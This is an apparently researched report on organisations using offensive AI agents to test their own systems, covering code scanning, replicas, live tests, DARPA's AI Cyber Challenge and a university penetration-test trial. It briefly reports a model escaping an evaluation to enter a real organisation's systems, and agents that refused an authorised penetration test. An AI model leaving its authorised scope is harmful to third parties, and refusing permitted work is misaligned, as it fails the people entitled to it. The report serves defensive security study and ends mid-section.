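# Should defenders run frontier offensive AI agents against their own systems?

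## What does it mean for an organisation to attack itself with AI agents?

Organisations test the security of their computer systems by attacking them, or by paying others to do so, to try to find weaknesses before criminals do. For decades people did this work with the help of automated tools, but AI systems can now do much of it. An *offensive agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out attacks on computer systems with little or no human direction. In a *self-test*, an organisation has an offensive agent attack code or systems that the organisation owns or runs.

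The agent looks for *vulnerabilities*, or flaws for short. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. Suppose a common make of window latch slips when someone jolts the frame from outside. The weak latch is the vulnerability. The jolt that opens the window is an *exploit*, a working way of using a flaw to gain access or cause harm. The maker's improved latch is a *patch*, and it protects only the houses where someone has fitted it. Software follows the same pattern, except that one program may run in a million places, all with the same flaw.

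The owner's permission is the main thing that separates a test from a break-in. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) defines an attack to include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a system and attempts to compromise its integrity, availability or confidentiality. An owner who agrees to a test makes the access authorised, but the test can still compromise the system's integrity by altering data, its availability by halting it, or its confidentiality by exposing records. Most of the worry about self-tests comes from these risks.

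### Four kinds of test

Security teams had several ways of testing a system before AI agents arrived, and the names are easy to mix up.

| Test | Who attacks | Who gives permission | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software, which staff or a contractor run | The owner | A list of known flaws to patch |
| Penetration test | Testers from inside or outside the organisation | The owner, in written terms | An account of how far the testers got, and by what route |
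| Red team exercise | Testers who play the part of a real adversary | Senior management, sometimes without telling the security staff | A judgement on how well the defenders coped |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who keeps to the published rules | The owner, in advance and to all comers | Separate reports, with payment for the valid ones |

A vulnerability scanner identifies the software on each machine and matches it against a database of known flaws, as described in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It therefore misses flaws that nobody has recorded. It also produces many *false positives*, which are reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist, and it grades each flaw separately, although several minor flaws together can let an attacker in.

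Penetration testers try to exploit those combinations. They imitate real attackers, often against real systems and real data, and use one weakness to get to the next. NHS Digital's *Penetration testing*, guidance for English health bodies, distinguishes a penetration test from a scan mostly by intent, since the test has a defined goal, such as getting into an account with higher privileges. A tester who finds a weakness also goes on to see what it can lead to. For that reason, a scan better fits the comparison in *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which likens a penetration test to a visit to the doctor to look for high blood pressure. Because testers act on the weaknesses they find, they and the owner first agree *rules of engagement*, the written terms that fix the targets, times, forbidden actions, contacts and stopping rules. The test's *scope*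 is the systems and actions that the authorisation covers.

A red team exercise also tests the defenders. NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* defines it as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's mission or business processes under realistic conditions. The NIST control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises* extends the aims of a penetration test to include the organisation's ability to defend itself, and it allows attempts to trick staff alongside technical attacks.

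An organisation that runs a bug bounty gives up choosing its attackers. In the version open to US federal agencies, an agency invites public security researchers to search specific systems, and sets and funds the rewards itself (CISA, 2024). Bounties pay for valid and impactful findings of certain types (CISA, *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*), so a researcher can work for a month and earn nothing.

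In any of these tests, an agent could in principle play the attacker. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes plans, uses software tools, observes the results and adapts its next action to them. An agent that gets an odd reply from a server can investigate it, drop the lead if it goes nowhere, and return to it later with information found elsewhere, whereas a scanner works through its checks regardless of what it finds. The people who set up an agent decide how much freedom it has. The survey grades systems from level 0, which only recommends actions, to level 3, which works from start to finish with minimal or no human intervention, and notes that the same model can be used in a cautious system or a highly autonomous one. Across the 274 papers surveyed, offensive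 agents had more autonomy than defensive agents, which often have to wait for a person's approval.

### Three forms of self-test

A hypothetical hospital owns its booking website and the code behind it, which a local firm wrote to order. A supplier keeps the patient records of this hospital and forty others on its own servers. The infusion pumps, monitors and imaging machines on the wards are all on the hospital's network, and some are fifteen years old. Their manufacturers own the software inside them. A board member asks whether the hospital should run an AI agent against itself. The answer depends on whether the agent would read source code, attack a replica or attack a live system.

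In the mildest form, an agent reads a program's source code, the text programmers write to build it, and searches for flaws without touching the running program. Scarfone and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2008 between examination (studying documents, settings and logs) and testing (hands-on work with systems). Examination typically has no effect on the systems, but testing can.

An agent that reads a program's code can find flaws in parts of it that an outside attacker might take weeks to reach, including flaws that are not in any scanner's database. But the code alone will not show how the hospital has set up the program or whether another defence blocks access to the flaw, so some findings will be false positives and others will matter little in practice. One commercial example is Claude Security, from the AI developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity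 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it scans code the customer owns and returns each finding with confidence and severity ratings and a suggested repair. A person has to review and approve every patch.

The hospital could therefore have an agent read the booking website's code this week. The main risk is disclosure, because the code goes to an outside company and the agent produces a list of the site's weak points. The hospital doesn't have the source code for the records system or the pumps, so the best it can do is ask the supplier and the manufacturers whether they have had their own code read. An agent that starts running the program to confirm what it found is no longer only reading code, and it needs a safe place to run it.

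That place is a *replica*, a separate copy of a system that the organisation sets up so that tests cannot harm the original. Scarfone and colleagues recommend testing on duplicates for this reason. On a replica, the agent can confirm that an exploit works, or that two small flaws combine into a large one, and no appointments are lost if the copy crashes.

A replica reveals more when it closely matches the real system. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined the practice targets used in 19 papers on attacks by language models. All but two of the papers tested attacks on single machines, and Happe and Cito suggest that puzzles from hacking contests may not fully represent real penetration tests. A hospital copying its own website should be able to make a closer match than these research set-ups, but the copy will usually leave out things that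 accumulate around a real system, such as a forgotten server or an account that six people share.

If the hospital fills a replica with real patient data, the data can leak from there too, so it should invent the patients. A replica can also do harm if it is not fully isolated, because an agent attacking it may reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a model reached the internet during a security exercise and got into a real organisation's systems. The hospital can copy its website cheaply and, at some expense, buy a spare pump of each model to attack on a bench. It cannot copy the records system unless the supplier helps.

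A *live system* is one that real users or operations depend on. Only an attack on the live system shows the settings actually in use, the connections between systems, and whether staff notice the attack. This form of testing can also do the most harm. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a system may halt unexpectedly whenever a tester interacts directly with it, and that experienced penetration testers can reduce the risk of damage but not eliminate it. Leaving out the tests most likely to cause an outage helps, but it makes the exercise less realistic because real attackers don't limit themselves in this way.

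Scarfone and colleagues advise testing outside working hours. This suits the booking website, because if it goes down at three in the morning, a few people have to book later, but a hospital ward runs around the clock. They also caution that some scans can make older systems fail, and the hospital's older systems include machines attached to patients. They add that active wireless scanning can reach devices belonging to neighbouring organisations or to visitors, and a hospital has many visitors. There seems little reason to run an agent against pumps in use when testing a spare one on a bench would show most of the same flaws.

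The hospital neither owns nor runs the records system, so attacking it would not be a self-test, and only the supplier can agree to such an attack. But the booking website presumably exchanges data with the records system. An agent that is good at following one weakness to the next could follow that connection, so the hospital would have to rule it out of scope in advance. If the agent finds a flaw on the supplier's side anyway, the UK government's *Penetration testing* (2016) advises contacting the other organisation's security lead or passing the finding to the National Cyber Security Centre.

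### Who can use the strongest models

The hospital could not simply buy the most capable agent and run it against its network. Developers sell their strongest models with *cyber safeguards*, the filters and refusals that limit a model's use for hacking, and lift them only for customers they have approved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released under two names: Fable, which has the safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply and pass vetting. OpenAI released its own security model on 5 November 2026, four days before Anthropic's release. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that it went first to a small number of approved customers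 because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

Project Glasswing is the largest of these arrangements with published figures. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give the organisations behind critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. The launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). More than 40 other organisations also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in healthcare, power and water (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A newer model, Mythos 5, then replaced the Preview.

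Partners have used the model mainly to scan their own codebases, where they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the time of the June announcement. Glasswing's results therefore bear mainly on reading source code, and boards should be cautious about treating them as evidence about attacks on live systems. Access is also easier to get for code scanning. Since August, business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which gives them the findings but no direct access to the model. Organisations that want to use the model more freely have to go through vetting. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a similar division between two tiers: one is for work such as code review, the other for security testing and confirming that exploits work.

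### Four costs

An organisation has to weigh what a self-test finds against four risks. The most obvious is that the agent may stop a system or corrupt its data. The agent may also attack a system that the authorisation does not cover, possibly one that belongs to someone else. The findings may leak, and a report of unrepaired flaws would be useful to any thief. CISA's directive notes that early disclosure can lead to exploitation before the owner has had a chance to make repairs. Finally, the organisation may be legally liable to the owners of any system the agent wrongly entered, the people whose data it saw, or a supplier whose contract forbids testing.

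*Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026), a post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends a precaution against each of these risks: a block on destructive commands that the agent cannot bypass, network filters that keep it within scope, masking of personal data in prompts, logs and reports, and contracts and insurance that explicitly cover what the agent does by itself. It also recommends an emergency stop button and human approval for high-risk actions. The post promotes AI penetration testing, so its list is unlikely to reflect hostility to the practice. Each precaution reduces a risk without removing it. The hospital would need all of them to test its live website, but very few to have an agent read the site's code.

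## What have competitions in automated vulnerability discovery shown?

Competitions are one of the few places to learn what share of flaws an automated system catches, because the organisers can plant the flaws themselves and so know how many there are. An organisation that runs an agent on its own code cannot tell how many flaws the agent missed, because nobody knows how many the code had to begin with. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two most important competitions.

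In the one-day final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, computers attacked one another's programs and repaired their own without human help. DARPA (2016) billed it as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won and earned an invitation to a hacking contest for human teams. But the programs were simplified, written for the contest and run on a special operating system, so the result was little evidence of how well such systems would work on software people use.

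### Real programs, planted flaws

DARPA switched to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, for the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. The projects included the file-transfer tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and several programs that handle medical data. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist had built a *cyber reasoning system*, which combines language models with older analysis tools to find flaws and write patches without human intervention.

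Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final. Some of them competed, several on the winning team, and others organised the contest, so they know it first-hand but are hardly neutral about its worth. The organisers made 48 scored tasks from 24 projects and hid 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. In 16 tasks a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and in the other 32 the system had to work out whether a recent change to the code had introduced one. Eight tasks had no planted flaws, so a system could score on them only by finding real ones.

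Each team had $85,000 for rented computers and $50,000 for language models, and the round lasted about 143 hours. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's patching component, reports that teams could not intervene in their systems after launch. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, adds that the systems had internet access only to the approved models and the materials needed to build the systems.

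A system could earn points in four ways. A *proof of vulnerability*, an input that makes the program fail, earned up to 2 points, and a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program earned up to 6. The organisers also sent out 13 alerts like those from a scanning tool, five of them false, and correctly judging whether an alert was real earned up to 1 point. Systems could also bundle submissions that concerned the same flaw, gaining up to 7 points if the bundle was correct and losing up to 7 if it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights reflect how much developer time each piece of work saves or wastes. Slower answers earned less, down to half marks at the deadline.

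Wrong submissions also reduced a team's total for the task, but the penalty was small unless most submissions were wrong. A team lost a negligible amount if a tenth of its submissions were wrong, 6% if half were, and 13% if 60% were. These figures are consistent with a loss equal to the share of wrong submissions raised to the fourth power.

### What the systems found

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. At the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

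The 86% figure combines the results of seven systems, but an organisation will usually run only one. The figures below come from Kim and colleagues, except for the last column, which divides each team's spending by the number of planted flaws it found.

| Team | Score | Correct submissions | Planted flaws found | Spending | Spending per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 43 | $103,300 | $2,400 |
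| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 28 | $39,600 | $1,400 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 34 | $31,800 | $900 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 28 | $75,400 | $2,700 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 28 | $57,800 | $2,100 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 41 | $39,800 | $1,000 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

So the best system found about two thirds of the planted flaws, and four of the other six found fewer than half.

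DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is loose because Carney's slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, count each successful proof, patch, alert verdict or bundle as a task, so a single flaw can account for several. The cost per flaw in the table is fairer to compare with a bounty. It is still low, though it leaves out the two years that the teams spent building their systems.

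The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, though counts differ. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches, in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the competition's database, count 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. The fund hired the security firm Ada Logics to check the findings before any maintainer had to read them.

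The engineers reproduced all 27, but several did not matter. Maintainers had already fixed some. Google's own testing service had found another earlier, and the project had left it unfixed. Others fell outside what the project considers a security problem. For example, the Apache POI project warns users of its Java library to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so it doesn't treat such an error as a vulnerability. None of these was a false positive in the usual sense, since the program did fail. A hospital that received the same list would still have to check whether an attacker could exploit each one.

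### Why the winner won

Team Atlanta won mainly because its system kept running. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of seven phases. The most likely trigger was a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system lost its central scheduler when a machine ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as the winner but had a bug in the part that submitted patches, and it finished with about a quarter of the winner's score.

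The winning system, Atlantis, has five parts under one manager. Three look for flaws: one in C programs, one in Java programs and one in both. They combine language models with *fuzzing*, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. The fourth uses eight different agents to write patches and stops when one produces a patch that passes the checks. The fifth assesses scanner alerts. The manager divides the budget, re-runs each reported failure in a copy of the organisers' environment, discards duplicates and submits the rest. Kim and colleagues report, from incomplete logs, that 118 of the system's 1,003 proofs of vulnerability passed verification.

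Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary methods separately, under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, patched 33 when given the proof. They conclude that a system that did only these things reliably could have placed in the top three. Language models did add something, as six of the systems each solved between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Together they solved 22 such flaws, 15 of them in tasks that came with a recent code change. This is a reason for organisations to have an agent check each change as developers make it, since a few hundred altered lines are far less to search than a whole program.

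The systems' patches need more caution than the vulnerabilities they report. About one in six of Team Atlanta's patches and one in five of Trail of Bits' were wrong. When experts read patches that had passed every automatic check, they found 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of another stand-alone agent's to be wrong. Some patches stopped the failure without fixing its cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a larger check by the team behind OSS-CRS, a tool for running the finalists' systems. The team read 630 AI-written patches and found between 20% and 40% of them wrong, although all the wrong ones had passed the automatic tests. If an automatic repair made the hospital's booking website double-book a clinic, the tests might well not detect it.

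### What became of the systems

All seven teams released their code, as the rules required, but more than six months later hardly anyone else could use it. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven code bases were tied to the competition's cloud set-up, which had since shut down. Atlantis, one of the seven systems, needed more than 20 rented machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. When Chin and colleagues presented the work at a conference in August 2026, they had changed "all seven" to "the majority".

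Their remedy was OSS-CRS, which lets the systems run on an organisation's own machines and caps how much each can spend. They moved Atlantis onto it, ran it on eight open-source projects and found ten unknown bugs, three of high severity. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over the project in April 2026. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and that the Fuzzing Brain team has found 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. These tallies are in some ways better evidence than the final, because nobody planted the flaws and the people who judged them had no stake in the contest, though the tallies don't show what the systems missed.

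DARPA and its partners also set aside $1.4 million for teams that show they have deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record. The ACTION AI Institute announced that Shellphish's system is moving to a start-up.

### The contests of 2026

Most of the contests reported in 2026 instead have entrants solve prepared security puzzles against the clock. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in August that at the training company Hack The Box, teams that used AI solved the puzzles faster, but the best human team solved more of them than the best AI team. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that median solving times are falling and that more teams now solve every puzzle.

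In July, an AI entrant competed in the Codegate final in Seoul for the first time and came 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). A South Korean government contest in AI hacking defence drew 260 teams, and one task in the final required contestants to design and build their own agents. A team from the security company AhnLab won (안, 2026, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*). The winners were people using AI, so the result provides little evidence of how an agent performs on its own.

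Rankings of this kind go out of date quickly. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reports that by early December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest *cyber range* built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A cyber range is a practice network for attackers and defenders, so this result is more directly relevant to replicas than any puzzle result.

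Outside the contests, discovery in source code has advanced well beyond the 2025 final. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports a single run that validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and generated patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,270 per flaw, which is in the same range as the contest's costs. The flaws are more serious than most crashes because each could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take wider control of it. In something closer to a contest, British government departments ran hackathons with frontier models on their own systems and found more than 400 flaws, according to *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026).

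The share of flaws found in the 2025 final is therefore best read as a lower bound for current systems on the same flaws. The entrants mostly used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

### From a contest to a self-test

A stronger model would not change the conditions under which the entrants worked, and those conditions decide what the results can tell the hospital.

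The entrants had the source code, existing *harnesses* (small programs that feed inputs into a chosen part of the software), and automatic detectors to recognise failures. The organisers left five projects out of the scoring because they had no harnesses. The hospital's booking website comes from a local firm and probably has none either, so a person or an agent would have to write them first. The contest also covered only flaws in code, so it did not test for the forgotten server or the account that six people share, two of the things most likely to let an intruder into a hospital.

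Every target was an isolated copy, so a system could make Wireshark fail repeatedly without harming anyone. When a system overloaded its own computers, its team lost points. The same overload on a hospital server that also takes bookings would disrupt the hospital's bookings. The contest was not designed to measure this kind of harm, so a high score doesn't show that a system can avoid disrupting live services.

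The contest was also designed so that every target was legal to attack. No entrant had to decide whether a machine belonged to somebody else, and without internet access the systems had few chances to attack anything out of scope. The contest therefore provides no evidence on whether agents stay within their scope.

Finally, the organisers could check the results, because they knew where the planted flaws were and had people review the patches by hand afterwards. Even so, the real flaws needed several further rounds of work by Ada Logics before it was clear which ones mattered. An organisation that tests its own systems has to arrange this checking itself, and the $152 does not include the cost.

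The results are strong evidence for having an agent read code, and good evidence for letting it confirm its findings on a replica, at least for well-prepared C and Java programs. They provide almost no evidence about using agents on live systems. That evidence has to come from trials on working networks.

### What an organisation should count

DARPA's scoring sensibly discouraged teams from focusing on the number of flaws found, a figure that organisations running self-tests are often tempted to report. A patch was worth up to three times as many points as a proof, and Team Atlanta earned only about a fifth of its points from finding flaws. Duplicates of a correct proof earned nothing extra, which mattered because Lacrosse's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. The hospital could similarly count only distinct flaws that somebody has repaired, and count a repair only after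 a person has read it.

The penalty for wrong answers needs to be harsher than DARPA's. More than half of Theori's submissions were wrong, but the penalty took only about 7% of its points. That dropped it from second place to third and cost it $1.5 million in prize money, which was still a small penalty for so many errors. Even with those errors, Theori spent only about $151 per point, less than the $181 that second-place Trail of Bits (2025) advertised as efficient. A competition referee has the staff and budget to check that many wrong answers. Suppose the hospital's agent submits 40 reports, half of them wrong, and the one developer who knows the website needs two hours to check each. The wrong ones would take up a working week. Correct repairs per hour of staff work would be a more honest measure of the agent, because it counts that time directly.

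The scoring also did not account for how much harm a flaw could do. That may be reasonable in a contest, where the point is to compare systems, but the hospital should care more about one flaw that exposes patients' appointments than about ten that make a page load badly. It would have to add severity to its own scoring and deduct points for any disruption the test causes.

The contest's practice of planting flaws is worth copying. Before the test, the hospital could ask the firm that wrote the website to hide ten flaws in a replica, keep the list, and see how many the agent finds. If it finds only four, a clean report on the rest of the code shouldn't reassure anyone. Ten is a small sample, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but without a check like this the hospital would have no idea how much the agent had missed.

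## How much do agents find that other tests miss?

Suppose the hospital already pays for a monthly network scan and a week of penetration testing each spring. An offensive agent could add to this in four ways. It could test more systems, including those the testers never have time for, or test the same systems more often. It could go deeper, following one weakness to the next until it reaches something important. Or it could find flaws that the scanner and the testers would overlook. The evidence for these four benefits is uneven, and an organisation that needs one may gain little from another, even though people tend to call them all "better coverage".

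### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten security professionals with several agents on the same live network. The network belonged to a large research university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines, most running Unix-type operating systems. The university already scanned its systems every month and set deadlines for repairs, so most of what the testers found were problems that the scanner had missed or that nobody had repaired yet.

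Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a prepared computer, and worked for up to ten hours over four days. The agents used an identical computer. Some were existing products, and one, ARTEMIS, was the researchers' own. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and selects its next input. In the ARTEMIS scaffold, a supervising model keeps a task list and runs sub-agents, up to eight at a time in this trial. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before reporting it. One version of ARTEMIS used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, the mixed version, rotated models from three companies as supervisor and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

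Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard the flaw was to detect and to exploit. Testers who confirmed a flaw but did not exploit it earned no exploitation points and had a fifth of those points deducted from their score. A critical flaw (8 points) rated 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation was therefore worth 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if only confirmed. Lin and colleagues chose to reward difficulty, although penetration testers usually concentrate on flaws that are easy to exploit.

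| Place | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed version | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Professional 7 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
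| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It would also have come second if scored on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone. The professional who beat it had done a lot of preparation on the public side of the network before receiving the prepared computer. However, Lin and colleagues mention that they designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing ARTEMIS with one of the strongest professionals, so some of the agent's method may have come from a competitor.

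GPT-5's ranking depended heavily on the scaffold. It came seventh in ARTEMIS, ahead of half the professionals, but eleventh in one other scaffold and last in another. Claude Code and another existing agent refused the task, and a third stalled early, so all three found nothing. On a standard set of hacking puzzles, however, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in the scaffold that came last on the network, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. A hospital comparing those two scaffolds by puzzle scores would not have seen how differently they performed on the network.

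One of the researchers watched every agent session live and had three independent ways to stop it: ending the agent's process, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's network connection. A member of the university's IT department also watched the network's logs during the sessions. The rules forbade anything likely to interrupt a service, destroy data or lock people out of their accounts, and the researchers saw no human or AI tester break them.

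The IT staff also knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that their defences would otherwise have blocked. The results therefore don't show whether the university would have noticed or stopped a real intruder working in the same way. Lin and colleagues also note that ten hours is short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and that there were too few participants for statistical tests. Each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run, so a repeat could have moved it several places. All the models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

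### What the agent missed, and what only it found

Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid, compared with 15 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one false positive, the server sent the agent back to the login page, but the agent reported that a default password had worked because the server returned a success code. Anyone looking at a screen would have seen the login page.

ARTEMIS worked through text commands and could not use a graphical page the way a person can. Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that let them take control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS reached the same device, reported some minor faults in its settings and moved on.

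Lin and colleagues tested whether the agent had missed flaws because it lacked the skill or because it had looked in the wrong place. They took four flaws that people had found and the agent had missed, and asked the GPT-5 version to find each one with five levels of hint, from a detailed description down to the name of the machine. With up to two hours per attempt, it succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and found each flaw at least once. The researchers concluded that the agent could carry out the attacks but often failed to recognise where one was possible.

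An owner can partly make up for this weakness by telling the agent what the staff know. The hospital's IT team could, for example, point out a server that nobody has touched since the last office move. The hospital would probably learn about more flaws, but the results would no longer show how far an outside attacker could get without that help.

Working through text commands helped ARTEMIS in one case. An old server had a management page with encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open it. The professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in. Lin and colleagues describe no other flaw that only agents exploited, but their full list of findings suggests there were more. Judging by their titles, at least four of the mixed version's nine valid findings had no counterpart among the professionals' findings. They concerned the department's name servers (rated critical),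 a file server (high), a lighting controller and a room-monitoring alarm (both low). A person with ten hours has little reason to examine the lights, but an agent can send a sub-agent to do so while it continues other work.

### One test sees a fraction

The ten professionals searched the same network and together found 49 distinct flaws. The top two found 13 each, or about a quarter of the total, and the average professional found about seven. Only 20 of the 69 valid reports repeated a flaw that another professional had reported, and at least half of those repeats were of two flaws that most of them found. Because their findings overlapped so little, there are probably many more flaws that none of them found.

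An owner who has already paid for one test should therefore compare an agent with a second human tester. Ten hours of the GPT-5 version cost about $182 in model fees and produced 6 valid findings, or about $30 per finding. Ten hours of the mixed version cost about $590 and produced 9, or about $66 per finding. The professionals charged $20,000 in total and produced 69 valid reports, or about $290 per report. For the two professionals who each found 13, the cost was about $154 per report.

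These figures leave out the cost of the people who watched the agents. If two watchers, each paid a hypothetical $50 an hour, sat through all ten hours, each valid finding would cost $197 with the GPT-5 version and $177 with the mixed version. The agent would still be cheaper than the average professional but more expensive than the best two. The mixed version would become the cheaper one per finding despite its more expensive models, because the watchers cost the same for both versions. Most of the apparent saving comes from reducing supervision, and low model fees alone don't justify doing that on a live system.

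### More systems, and the same systems more often

Researchers who tested agents as penetration testers in 2026 mostly used practice targets, which make successes easier to count but are not systems that anyone's work depends on. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 300 isolated servers. Each ran one program with a published flaw beside one or three programs with no known flaw. They gave agents built on 19 models only a server's address and common security tools, and allowed three attempts at each server. An agent succeeded if it gained control of the server at least once.

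Success rates ranged from 10.7% for the weakest model to 69.3% for the strongest, and correlated closely with a model's general ability. Extra programs on a server did little to distract the agents. The newest models in the trial date from December 2025, so current models would probably do better.

The trial supports using agents to test more systems, since an agent might try every machine in a hospital and no penetration tester will. But all 30 flaws were already public, so a good scanner should recognise many of them. An agent would mainly help by confirming which of the scanner's findings let an intruder in, which matters when the list runs to hundreds of entries. Luo and colleagues also stopped each attempt at first access, so the trial didn't measure how far an agent could go afterwards.

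Testing more often can find flaws sooner. If a developer introduces a flaw on a random day and the hospital tests its website only once a year, in spring, the first test comes six months later on average. If an agent tests the website every week, the first test comes after half a week on average. Even if each run has only a one in three chance of catching the flaw, the hospital would learn of it after an average of two and a half weeks. This assumes that the runs are independent, but an agent that cannot recognise a flaw will miss it on every run.

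*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) showed that repeated runs find more flaws. All but one of the researchers work for Ethiack, a security company. They ran nine combinations of agent and model on three deliberately flawed applications, in which experts had listed 108 flaws. No combination found them all in one run. When the researchers pooled three runs, every combination improved on a measure that balances flaws found against false reports, though by very different amounts. One agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled the share of flaws it found and stayed fairly precise, while another running the same model accumulated so many false reports that its score fell on a stricter measure.

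An organisation that wants to test every week should therefore first check how many false positives three or four runs produce. The better version of ARTEMIS produced two in ten hours, and two new ones a week would come to more than a hundred a year.

One of the three applications was built as a hacking puzzle with a single prize to capture, but the experts listed 20 flaws in it. An agent could have solved the puzzle and left 19 of them unreported. Conde and colleagues warn that the experts may have missed flaws too, so a report that matches nothing on their list may still describe a real one.

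### How many of the findings are real?

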